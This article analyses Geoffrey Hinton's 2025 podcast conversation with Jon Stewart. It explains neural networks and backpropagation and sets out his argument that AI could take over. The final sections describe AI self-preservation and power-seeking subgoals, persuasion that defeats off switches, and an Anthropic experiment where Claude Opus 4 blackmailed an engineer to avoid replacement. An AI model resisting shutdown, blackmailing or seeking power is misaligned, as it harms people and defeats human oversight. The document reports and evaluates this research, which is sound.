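# Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 conversation with Jon Stewart on The Weekly Show

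## The episode and the change of mind Hinton described

"AI: What Could Go Wrong?" is an episode of *The Weekly Show*, a podcast by the American comedian and television host Jon Stewart. It came out on 9 October 2025 and lasts about 100 minutes. Stewart's guest is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist, professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and joint winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Journalists often call him the godfather of artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton explains how the technology he helped to invent works and why he now thinks it is dangerous.

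That technology is the neural network, a program in which many simple units pass signals to one another over adjustable connections. It learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict the next word of a text. Hinton divides the gravest dangers into misuse, where people do harm by using AI for bad ends, and takeover, where AI systems gain control that people cannot take back.

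For roughly half the episode, Hinton teaches Stewart how a network learns to recognise a bird and then how it learns to predict a word. Stewart asks when Hinton began to worry, and his answer leads to a discussion of misuse, especially in elections, and then of the US, Chinese and European governments. The last long section is about whether machines have minds and whether people could simply unplug them. The episode ends with a few minutes on electricity use and the risk of a financial bubble. Ludditus' blog post *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* reproduces the show's own captions in full. The Singju Post's (2025) transcript is less reliable about who is speaking, and attributes some of Stewart's words to Hinton, such as "All right, fair enough".

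By then, Hinton had worked on neural networks for more than half a century. In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh, he recalled arriving there as a graduate student in 1972 with a plan for a program called LUDWIG, short for Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar. He first had to get neural networks to work, which nearly everyone around him thought was a waste of time. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just abandoned the approach. Hinton repeatedly promised to switch if he had nothing to show in six months, then asked for six more.

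In 1986 Hinton published his breakthrough paper on backpropagation with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, according to MIT Technology Review. Backpropagation calculates, for every connection in a network at once, which way to change it to reduce the network's error. Hinton was careful to tell Stewart that many different people had invented it. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognised common objects in photographs, and its success won much of the field over to his approach. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for the company the three had set up (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). Hinton worked there half-time until the end of April 2023, and his departure became public on 1 May. He told Stewart that when the Nobel committee telephoned in 2024, he did not believe the caller at first because he doesn't do physics.

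### What he told Stewart

Stewart asked Hinton when, in all those years of watching the networks improve, he had stepped back and thought "wait a second". "I did it too late," Hinton answered. He said he should have been more aware earlier, but he was "so entranced with making these things work". He had also expected the networks to take a very long time to work as well as people do, which would leave plenty of time to worry about machines trying to take over.

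This is an admission of inattention. Hinton had put off the question of danger because of a forecast, and he does not claim to have weighed the danger and found it small. The forecast was a natural one for him to make, since he had spent decades on an idea that gave poor results. He told the Edinburgh interviewers it was lucky he never warned his supervisor that the idea would take 50 years.

Hinton dates the change to the beginning of 2023 and gives three causes. The first was that "GPT had come out", by which he evidently meant ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022. The second was that he had already seen similar chatbots inside Google. The third was that he had been trying to make neural networks run on analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltages, instead of exact digits. That work led him to conclude that networks on digital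 computers are "just a better form of computation than us".

Only the third cause is explained in the episode, and it matters most. The chatbots showed only how well particular programs performed in a particular year, and a sceptic could answer that they were merely fluent. The comparison with analog hardware gave Hinton a reason that did not depend on how good any one chatbot was. Identical digital copies can pool what each has learned, which brains cannot do. So he changed his mind both about how soon machines might match people and about whether the brain was the better design.

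### The accounts he gave in 2023

Hinton had told this story many times before, starting in the months when his views were changing. The CBS journalist Brook Silva-Braga interviewed him on 1 March 2023 (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023), while he still worked at Google. Hinton said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but he now thought it might be 20 years or less. Asked about the odds of AI trying to wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable" (CBS News, *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI*, 2023).

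Two months later he was far blunter. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), adding that the machines would become much more intelligent than people. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for The Spectator, that there was now "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, a threat he had previously ignored, and that he had not slept properly for months. The difference between March and May may partly reflect a real change of view, but part of it is probably due to his change of employment, because he told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself and that he had been aware of doing so.

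Hinton told Stewart that he changed his mind in early 2023, but other accounts point to 2022. Cade Metz, who broke the news of Hinton's departure in The New York Times, dated the change to 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems using much more data. Metz wrote that Hinton had previously thought such systems were a powerful way to handle language but inferior to the human way. Hinton also implied 2022 in The Spectator, where he said that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, he believed brains were better. The discrepancy matters little if, as the interviews suggest, he changed his mind over several months, first unsettled by Google's internal models and then reaching his conclusion after ChatGPT.

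When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton named PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. In 2025 he told Stewart only about "similar chatbots at Google". The analog work appears in neither Metz's article nor Lazarus's, though Lazarus does report the argument it led to, that when one digital copy learns something, the others can have it at once.

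In every version of the story over those two and a half years, Hinton had thought machines with human-level ability were decades away until the new language models persuaded him that such machines were much closer. His fear of an AI takeover was new in 2023, but his worry about bad uses of AI was older. Metz reported that Hinton had left the United States for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he had long opposed robot soldiers.

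Hinton's most conspicuous omission with Stewart was any mention of regret. Metz had written that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, and quoted what Hinton called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Headline writers reported the regret but omitted the word "part". Yet in the same week Hinton told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets. He said the decision to work on AI might turn out to have been unfortunate, but it was wise when he made it because the benefits looked certain and the risks remote. That autumn he told *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets because of AI's potential for good, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023).

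He gave a more exact answer in 2025, when Jany Hejuan Zhao asked him the question for TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said he felt no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something one knew at the time to be wrong. He distinguished this from regret in hindsight and said that with the same knowledge he would make the same choices again. He also repeated his old excuse, this time estimating that without him AI might have arrived a week or two later.

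Stewart never asked about regret, so its absence from the episode proves little. Hinton's remark "I should have done it earlier" comes close, but he is sorry only that he did not start worrying sooner and does not suggest that he should have worked on something else. When asked about dangerous research, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, on the pull of anything "technically sweet". Metz noted in 2023 that Hinton had stopped doing this. Hinton now describes much the same pull, being "entranced", as a fault.

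The episode also passes over why he left Google. Fortune had reported that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, and many people still tell the story that way. On the day Metz's article appeared, Hinton posted a correction to one part of that story, saying he had left so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, not so that he could criticise Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* reproduces the post. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he could not talk freely about those dangers while Google paid him, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* also includes those remarks.

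Age was also one of Hinton's reasons for leaving Google. He gave Lazarus three reasons, the first being that he was 75 and found the technical work harder and harder. The others were self-censorship and a wish to praise Google's conduct and be believed. In June 2024 he told the Edinburgh interviewers that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He told TMTPost that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the Times on 1 May. He had shifted from presenting the warning as his reason for leaving to presenting it as his reason for choosing that moment. The later version does not look like an afterthought, since he mentioned his age in the first week, but it makes his departure somewhat less dramatic than a resignation on principle.

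### How he addressed Stewart's audience

Stewart began by saying that, in his experience, AI was "a slightly more flattering search engine", and he played the pupil throughout. When he guessed at what came next, Hinton told him he was jumping ahead. He asked whether he had moved up from the introductory course, and Hinton compared him to the smart student in the front row who knows nothing but asks good questions. Some of his guesses were useful. When Stewart began to say that brain cells sounded "almost a social" affair, Hinton took up the idea and compared them to political coalitions, a comparison he used for the next several minutes.

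Hinton had combined lesson and warning before, for instance in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, but seldom at such length for a comedian's audience. Putting the lesson first makes the warning easier to follow. By the time he says that digital copies can average the changes they want to make to their connection strengths, a listener who has followed the bird example knows what a connection strength is and why anyone would change it. Without the lesson, listeners would have to take the main reason for his change of mind on trust. The drawback is that someone who stops listening after forty minutes has heard a lot about the bird example and almost nothing about danger. Stewart saw the problem, and in his introduction he promised that they would get to the "it will kill us all part".

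That part still came up early, as a joke. During the bird example, Stewart said this was the thing that would kill everyone in ten years. Hinton said "Yeah", then corrected himself, saying he meant an advance on it, and "not necessarily kill us all, but maybe".

Most of Hinton's jokes are dry and many are political. He says that North Korea would love brains that simply executed rules, that a chatbot's wish to please is "a bit like the attorney general", and that if an AI bubble bursts, America is lucky to have a president who will manage it sensibly. At least one joke is also an argument. When Stewart suggests that people could unplug a dangerous machine, Hinton replies that a person who wants to invade the US capital need not go there and only has to be good at persuasion. He also reuses jokes and examples. When Stewart worries that an AI might play innocent, Hinton's reply, "I'm afraid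 I can't answer that, Jon", borrows from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He had made nearly the same joke to Lazarus in 2023. He uses pink elephants to explain subjective experience both in Stewart's episode, where LSD causes them, and in the TMTPost interview, where drink does.

Stewart was delighted with Hinton's teaching and called it the clearest explanation he had ever had. His first words after Hinton left were "Holy shit." His producers, Brittany Mehmedovic and Gillian Spear, joined him for the closing minutes. Mehmedovic wondered whether Hinton offered summer school. Spear planned to listen again at half speed, and asked what would finally make countries coordinate. Stewart guessed that this would happen only after Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

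Stewart seems to have absorbed the lesson more fully than the warning. Reviewing the dangers near the end, he said he was really worried about bad actors with AI weapons, while an AI turning on humans was "harder for me to wrap my head around". Hinton had left Google to warn about that second danger. The blogger behind Ludditus complained of "98 minutes of chit-chatting", then posted the captions so he could read them at his own speed. There is no evidence of how the episode affected the wider audience's opinions.

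## How Hinton explained neural networks

Hinton begins with a single brain cell, or neuron. He tells Stewart that all it can do is "sometimes go ping". Each ping it receives from another neuron counts as a number of votes for or against it pinging too. That number is the strength of the connection between the two neurons, and the brain learns mainly by changing these strengths.

An artificial neuron does this with arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming signal x by the strength w of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold θ:

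w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Researchers call the connection strengths weights, and a negative weight is a vote against the neuron firing. Most modern networks use neurons whose output changes gradually instead of switching between on and off. The learning method Hinton goes on to describe needs this, because a tiny change in a weight would usually not affect the output of an on/off neuron.

Hinton's first answer to how connection strengths should change is a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. If neuron A pings and neuron B pings shortly afterwards, the connection from A to B gets stronger. The change in the connection's strength, w, is η × a × b, where a and b are the activities of the two neurons and η is a small step size. Because activities are never negative, the rule never weakens a connection. Stronger connections cause more joint firing, which strengthens them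 further, until every neuron fires at once "and you have a seizure".

Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, found a related fault by reasoning about Hebb's network. Neurons that fire together help one another reach the firing threshold, so activity feeds on itself and the network can settle only at "full on" or "full off". He proposed adding neurons that inhibit their neighbours. Hinton says only that something must make connections weaker as well as stronger, and biologists are still working out what does this in the brain. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, report that the stabilising processes experimenters had measured were too slow to keep simulated networks under control.

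### Building a bird detector by hand

Hinton then uses the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bird. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives the network a million brightness values, none of which is evidence of a bird on its own. The bird might be an ostrich up close or a seagull in the distance. Hinton first describes how a patient person would wire the network by hand, so that Stewart knows what it will have to learn.

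The first layer finds edges. For example, a neuron might take input from two columns of three pixels, side by side, with brightness running from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Each left-hand pixel has a weight of +1, each right-hand pixel has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 2. If the left column is bright and the right column is dark, the total is 3 − 0 = 3 and the neuron pings. An evenly bright patch gives 3 − 3 = 0, and an evenly dark one also gives 0. A faint edge, with 0.6 on the left and 0.3 on the right, gives only 0.9, which is below the threshold. An edge facing the other way gives −3, so it needs its own detector. This is why Hinton wants "a gazillion" detectors, covering every position, orientation and scale.

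Neurons in the next layer detect combinations of edges. Three edges sloping one way and three sloping the other, meeting at a point, might be a beak, and a rough ring of edges might be an eye. Higher up, a neuron pings when a possible beak and a possible eye are in the right positions to form a head. Another combines heads, feet and wing tips as evidence for "bird". The evidence improves with each layer. Hinton gave almost the same lesson to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in the interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, where he said that the corner of a table can also look like a beak.

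### Learning the strengths instead

Wiring all this by hand would take "like, forever", so Hinton supposes that the builder is lazy and starts with small random weights. When shown a picture of a bird, the network outputs 50% bird, 50% not bird. The builder then increases one weight slightly and keeps the change if the output moves to 50.01% bird. But a change that helps with one picture may hurt with others, so each trial needs a batch of pictures, and each weight needs many changes. With a trillion connections, the method is hopelessly slow.

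Backpropagation replaces the trials with a calculation. Hinton tells Stewart that it is "fairly straightforward" for anyone who has done calculus, but doesn't explain it further. A network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no thresholds is enough to show how it works. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.25 and the second weight is 2. The hidden neuron's activity is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the output is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, or "50% bird". The picture does show a bird, so the output should be 1. The error E, defined as half the square of the gap, is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

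Next, work backwards from the output, finding how fast E changes with each quantity:

- Output: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5
- Second weight: −0.5 × 0.25 (the hidden activity) = −0.125
- Hidden neuron: −0.5 × 2 (the second weight) = −1
- First weight: −1 × 1 (the input) = −1

Both weights have negative figures, so increasing either one reduces the error, and the first weight has eight times as much effect. The update rule is:

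new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of E with that weight)

With η = 0.01, the weights become 0.26 and 2.00125. The output rises to about 0.52 and the error falls to about 0.115. In a larger network, the figure calculated for a hidden neuron is used for every connection leading into it, so no connection needs its own trial. Neurons in practical networks also apply a curved function to their totals, and the backward calculation multiplies by the slope of that curve.

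Hinton says backpropagation makes learning "a trillion times faster" than testing connections separately. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives the figures needed to check this. Testing connections separately takes about one run of the network per connection. Backpropagation finds all the rates of change with the computation of two or three runs, and always fewer than six. For a trillion connections, backpropagation is roughly 300 to 500 billion times faster. Hinton's figure is two or three times too high, which matters little in a podcast conversation. But the speed-up depends on the size of the network, and a trillion connections is the scale of the largest language models. The 2012 network that made Hinton's approach famous had about 60 million, so its speed-up was in the tens of millions. Backpropagation also uses more memory,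 because the computer has to store the results of the forward run.

Hinton says that after a month of training, you can look inside the network and find that it has made its own edge detectors, beak detectors and eye detectors. The first layer of the 2012 network did learn edge detectors without instruction. Hinton's description oversimplifies the higher layers, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a recognisable feature may be spread over many neurons. He does warn Stewart that some of what the network builds is very hard to interpret.

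### The disappointment of 1986

Hinton's statement that many people invented backpropagation is correct. Seppo Linnainmaa described it in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, according to *Who invented backpropagation?*. The thesis was in Finnish and never published. Liu judges in *Backstory of backpropagation* that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity". Paul Werbos says he developed the method in 1971 and struggled for about a decade to publish it. Baydin and colleagues trace its essentials to 1960s control theory.

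Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams contributed the finding that hidden neurons trained with backpropagation come to represent important features of the task, which they reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Hinton described their contribution the same way to Mounk. This finding matters more to the bird lesson than who had the formula first, because the lesson depends on the network learning to detect beaks on its own.

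"We were very disappointed when it didn't work," Hinton tells Stewart about backpropagation. He gave Mounk more detail, saying that it was fairly good at reading postcodes and that a system using it at one point read the amounts on about a tenth of North American cheques, but that it could not recognise objects in real photographs. Many critics thought the problem was fundamental. They expected a network that improved by small steps to get stuck, like a climber who only walks uphill and ends on a foothill. Hinton said experience proved them wrong, because large networks reliably reach a very high peak, even if it isn't Everest.

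The networks lacked data and computing power. Hinton first tells Stewart that they needed about a billion times more computation, then says it "may be more like a factor of a million". *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that. At those rates, computation grew several hundred thousand times from 1986 to 2012, when networks began to beat other methods at vision. The increase since 1986 passed a billion times around 2018, when large language models were getting started. Hinton was talking about vision, so he was right to lower his figure.

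His explanation of where the computation came from is less complete. He says the area of a transistor has shrunk by a factor of a million since 1972, which is about right. Intel's 8008 processor of 1972 had 250 transistors per square millimetre, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has nearly 100 million, or about 400,000 times as many. But the disappointment came in 1986, and the H100 has fewer than 40,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre as Intel's 386 chip of 1985. The rest of the growth in computation came from faster chips, designs suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, and money to run thousands of chips together for months. Hinton did credit Nvidia's graphics chips when he spoke to Mounk.

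He also gives the web too much credit for the data. The web supplied photographs, but a network learning to recognise birds also needs labels showing which photographs contain them. Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor, organised the labelling of millions of images. Hinton called her work "crucial" in the Mounk interview but didn't mention it when explaining neural networks to Stewart.

### From birds to words

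Language does not need such labelling, because every document already contains the right answers. The network predicts the next word and is then shown the actual one.

Hinton tells Stewart that a language model first turns each word into a large set of active features. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" activate nearly the same neurons because they mean similar things. In practice, each word or fragment of a word becomes a long list of numbers, and similar words get similar lists. Later layers combine the features of all the words so far, much as the bird network combined edges, until they activate features of the next word. The model then assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

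Suppose the text so far is "fish and", the correct next word is "chips", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The standard error measure is the negative logarithm of that probability. It produces a signal at the output for each word, which is the probability minus one for the correct word, here −0.8, and the probability itself for every other word. Hinton's statement that the computer sends back the "discrepancy" between the prediction and the correct answer is literally true. Backpropagation carries those numbers back through the network, and next time "chips" becomes a little more likely. To write text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

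The biggest omission in this account is attention, which Google researchers made the basis of language models in 2017. Hinton says only that the neurons "all interact with each other". In his bird network, the influence of one neuron on another is fixed once training ends. With attention, the model recalculates at each word how much every earlier word should affect it. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a model can draw heavily on "trophy" when it processes "it". If "small" replaces "big", the model can draw on "suitcase" instead when it processes a word after "it". Without a mechanism like this, it is hard to see how a model could handle a long document by combining features.

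### Human feedback and the Grok example

A model trained only to predict words may produce text that is unpleasant or "just plain wrong", so companies have people judge its answers. Hinton compares this to training a dog. He calls it "human reinforcement learning", though the usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a second network to predict their preferences. It then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

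Hinton considers this shaping "fairly superficial" and says that someone who takes the model later can easily reshape it. Researchers have repeatedly found that a modest amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training. This is mainly a worry for models whose weights anyone can download, since a company that keeps its weights private controls who can retrain them.

Stewart applies the idea to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He supposes that Musk found it too "woke" and gave it different "dopamine hits" until it became "mega-Hitler" (in Ludditus's transcript) or "MAGA Hitler" (in The Singju Post's). In July 2025, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" while posting antisemitic messages on X. Hinton accepts the premise and replies that operators control what they reinforce.

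xAI gave a different explanation. In its apology that month, the company blamed a change to code outside the language model, which was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The change included written instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. If that is right, nobody had altered Grok's rewards at all. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a brief technical mistake, and its account does not rule out that earlier training made Grok readier to behave this way. Still, the incident points to a means of control that Hinton never mentions. An operator can change a chatbot's behaviour in minutes by rewriting its instructions, which makes Stewart's worry about "the whim of its operator" stronger.

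Human approval is also no longer the only important source of reward. Developers now give models large numbers of mathematical and programming problems, check the answers automatically, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct ones. By 2026 this had become a large part of how the leading models were trained. Hinton tells Stewart that most of the learning is in predicting the next word, which describes the chatbots of 2023 better than their successors. He knew about the newer approach, and told Mounk that a system able to reason can generate its own training data, as chess programs do by playing against themselves. He said mathematics suits this because a system can try to prove its own conjectures.

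### Do language models understand?

Early in the episode, Hinton says that Google's old search engine matched keywords, whereas today's AI understands a question "in pretty much the same way people do". Stewart later objects that predicting words is "merely a statistical exercise". Hinton says the linguist Noam Chomsky makes the same objection, then asks Stewart how he decides what word to say next. Stewart has no idea. Hinton tells him that his brain does it much as a language model does, with active features that represent the words so far and activate features of the next one.

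This is good teaching but a weak argument, because Stewart's inability to describe his own mental processes is not evidence that they resemble a language model's.

Hinton gave Mounk a better argument that language models understand. A table of common phrases can predict "chips" after "fish and", and he thinks critics who call the models "stochastic parrots" have something like that table in mind. But such a table covers only common phrases. When the next word begins the answer to a question, predicting it well requires understanding the question. Training rewards good prediction, so it "forces" the model to understand. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract for a talk at MIT, Hinton dismisses the parrot view as a "crazy idea".

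"Forces" is too strong, because training rewards whatever improves prediction, including shortcuts that work on most of the text. Hinton's favourite example in 2023, which he gave in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, was ChatGPT's answer when asked to describe losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It wrote that socks are endowed with rights "by their manufacturer". Hinton took this to mean that it had grasped that a manufacturer is to a sock as God is to a person. It may have, but the web is full of parodies of the Declaration, so this one example can't settle whether it did.

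Looking inside the model is a better test, and Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. A table of phrases doesn't work this way, so the result strongly supports Hinton's picture of features that stand for meanings and combine to produce the next word.

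The same research also counts against the comparison "the same way people do". To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. It got the right answer, but when asked for its method, it incorrectly described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Another objection is that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean because it has no access to the things they refer to, as Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Hinton told On the Media that sensory input makes an intelligent system easier to build but is not necessary in principle. This dispute is partly about the word "meaning". The Dallas experiment is evidence of understanding in the sense of using relations between concepts to answer new questions, but text alone may not be enough for understanding in the sense of connecting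 words with the world. Many current models also learn from images.

Chomsky's deeper claim is that children must be born with some knowledge of language's structure, because they learn language so quickly and from so little. Hinton told Mounk that language models refute this because they learn grammar with no innate knowledge. The models do show that grammar is learnable from examples. But they are trained on trillions of words, far more than any child hears, so they don't show that a child could learn grammar without innate knowledge.

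Hinton himself stresses this difference. He told Mounk that a person lives for about two billion seconds and has roughly 100 trillion connections, while the largest models learn from trillions of examples with only about a trillion connections. Brains may therefore learn by another method. Quanta Magazine reported in 2021 that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others inspired by Hinton were looking for alternatives to backpropagation because it does not fit the brain's anatomy. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* presents a more hopeful view, that neural circuits could approximate it. Hinton calls the matter "a huge open question" and says no theory yet works really well. When Stewart asks whether these systems could come to function identically to human brains, Hinton makes a weaker, much more defensible claim, that they are "not exactly like us" but are much more like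 us than ordinary software is.

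## Why he thinks AI could take over

Hinton's fear is based on a difference between digital networks and brains: he told Stewart that the networks are a better form of computation "because they can share better". If 1,000 identical copies of a network run on 1,000 computers, each can read a different part of the internet. Each copy uses backpropagation to work out how its reading should change its connection strengths. The copies then pool these changes, and every copy applies the average.

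Take a connection that has a strength of 0.50 in each of four copies. After reading different documents, the copies propose changes of +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is:

(0.04 + 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.03) / 4 = +0.02

All four copies therefore set the connection to 0.52, and they update every other connection in the same way. They are still identical, so they can repeat the process with new documents. Each copy gains what all four have learned, though it has read only a quarter of the text. Stewart wondered why identical copies would propose different changes, and Hinton answered that they do so only because they see different data. People can't share what they learn this way because no two brains have the same wiring.

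Companies already train large models this way. When the thousand copies read equal amounts, averaging their changes gives the same result as one network learning from all the documents at once, but takes less time.

Hinton put numbers on the advantage in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A sentence carries about 100 bits, he said, while networks with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits. Even at one bit per connection, one round of averaging carries as much information as 10 billion sentences. Someone speaking a sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say them. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because bits exchanged are not the same as knowledge gained, and much of what the copies exchange is redundant. But even if engineers could compress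 it a thousandfold, 10 million sentences' worth would remain.

### Mortal computation

The idea came out of Hinton's work on analog hardware. In December 2022 he published *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper about learning without backpropagation. Backpropagation needs an exact description of how each neuron turns inputs into output, which nobody has for cheap analog chips that all differ slightly. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which develops the method, points out that it also avoids converting analog signals into digital ones for a backward pass.

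A network that learns this way exploits the quirks of its own chip, so its connection strengths are useless on any other. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). In the 2022 paper, he accepted that limitation for the sake of a machine that might run a trillion connections on a few watts. By the following autumn, he was stressing the limitation. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the abstract for a talk at MIT, he wrote that an old analog computer can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to mimic its outputs, and that "education is a slow and painful process". He concluded that large-scale digital computation was "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation.

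Hinton told Stewart that digital intelligences, by contrast, are immortal. Anyone who has saved the connection strengths can destroy the hardware, build more and load them again. He said this recreates "the same being" and called it "genuine resurrection". The new machine will certainly have the same abilities, but it is doubtful that it is the same being, since the same file can run on two machines at once, and they can't both be the original once their conversations diverge. For the takeover argument, it is enough that a model can survive the destruction of its computer if a person or an AI has kept a copy.

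A good objection to calling all this a better form of computation is that people learn from far less data. Hinton usually replies that even the biggest chatbots have about a hundredth of the brain's connections yet know far more. He told Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes*, in an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, that this suggests a "much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". But chatbots have read vastly more than any person. The comparison shows that digital networks are better at storing knowledge, though people are still better at learning from a few examples.

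Brains also use far less energy than AI. Art Dog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!*, a report of one of Hinton's talks, gives about 1 megawatt for a typical AI with many copies, some 50,000 times the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. Hinton still concluded that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available, according to justunsix's *Frontiers of AI*, notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025.

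A third objection, which limits the argument more, is that companies normally freeze a model's connection strengths before they release it, so a million copies talking to a million customers do not pool information from their conversations. A company can train a later model on records of those conversations, but that takes months. The sharing Hinton describes happens mainly during training, so it explains a model's broad knowledge better than it explains how released models might act together.

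### From smarter machines to the off switch

Hinton argues that machines will become much smarter than people and therefore better at persuasion, so nobody can rely on unplugging them to prevent a takeover.

Hinton told Stewart that most experts now expect machines to be much smarter than people within 20 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports the largest survey on the question, partly supports him. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 22 years after the episode. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. But outperforming people is a lower bar than being much smarter, and for automating every occupation, the 2023 forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Hinton's "most" was too strong, because the researchers disagreed widely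 and their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

Progress since then fits the earlier dates better, at least for intellectual work. Lichtenberg reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026) that Hinton was delighted at a New York conference that spring because an AI had just solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. AI systems have settled more famous problems since. Hinton predicted that they would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, which already looks cautious.

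Hinton's forecast about persuasion concerns machines much smarter than people, so experiments on today's models can only test whether AI is heading that way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or the model online. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was not clearly better than a person. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people bonuses for steering quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than they did.

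Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, partly by getting it to make more factual claims, which also became less accurate. Tailoring arguments to personal details and using a larger model mattered less. These results fit poorly with the idea that persuasiveness simply rises with intelligence, but they make superhuman persuasion look easier to build on purpose.

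None of these experiments resembles guarding an off switch, because the participants had little at stake and no instructions to resist. A closer test is the informal "AI box" game that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played in 2002. Playing a confined AI, he talked two people into letting him out, although their only task was to refuse. He never published the conversations, so the evidence is anecdotal. A data centre could also require several people to agree before keeping a suspect machine on. But Hinton's argument requires only that an off switch be no more reliable than the people in charge of it. He could have added that people may depend too heavily on a system to turn it off, or may notice the danger only after the system has copied itself elsewhere.

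### Why an AI would want control

Hinton never explains in the episode why an AI would want to take over. Stewart suggests that a sentient machine would have an ego and decide that people are idiots. Hinton says this makes sense, then changes the subject to what "sentient" means.

Hinton had given Thompson the missing argument three months earlier. An agent that carries out long tasks has to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. More power helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek it. It also can't achieve anything once someone has turned it off, so it will try to survive. Hinton first called this an instinct, then corrected himself and said that agents would work out the need to survive. The argument goes back at least to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, and philosophers call it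 instrumental convergence.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks people would have to design bad intentions into a model, according to Thompson in Digital Watch's transcript. The subgoal argument meets this objection because it doesn't assume bad intentions. As evidence, Hinton cited a model that blackmailed an engineer to avoid being turned off. Anthropic ran that experiment in 2025, using a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, but the model did adopt the subgoal without anyone assigning it.

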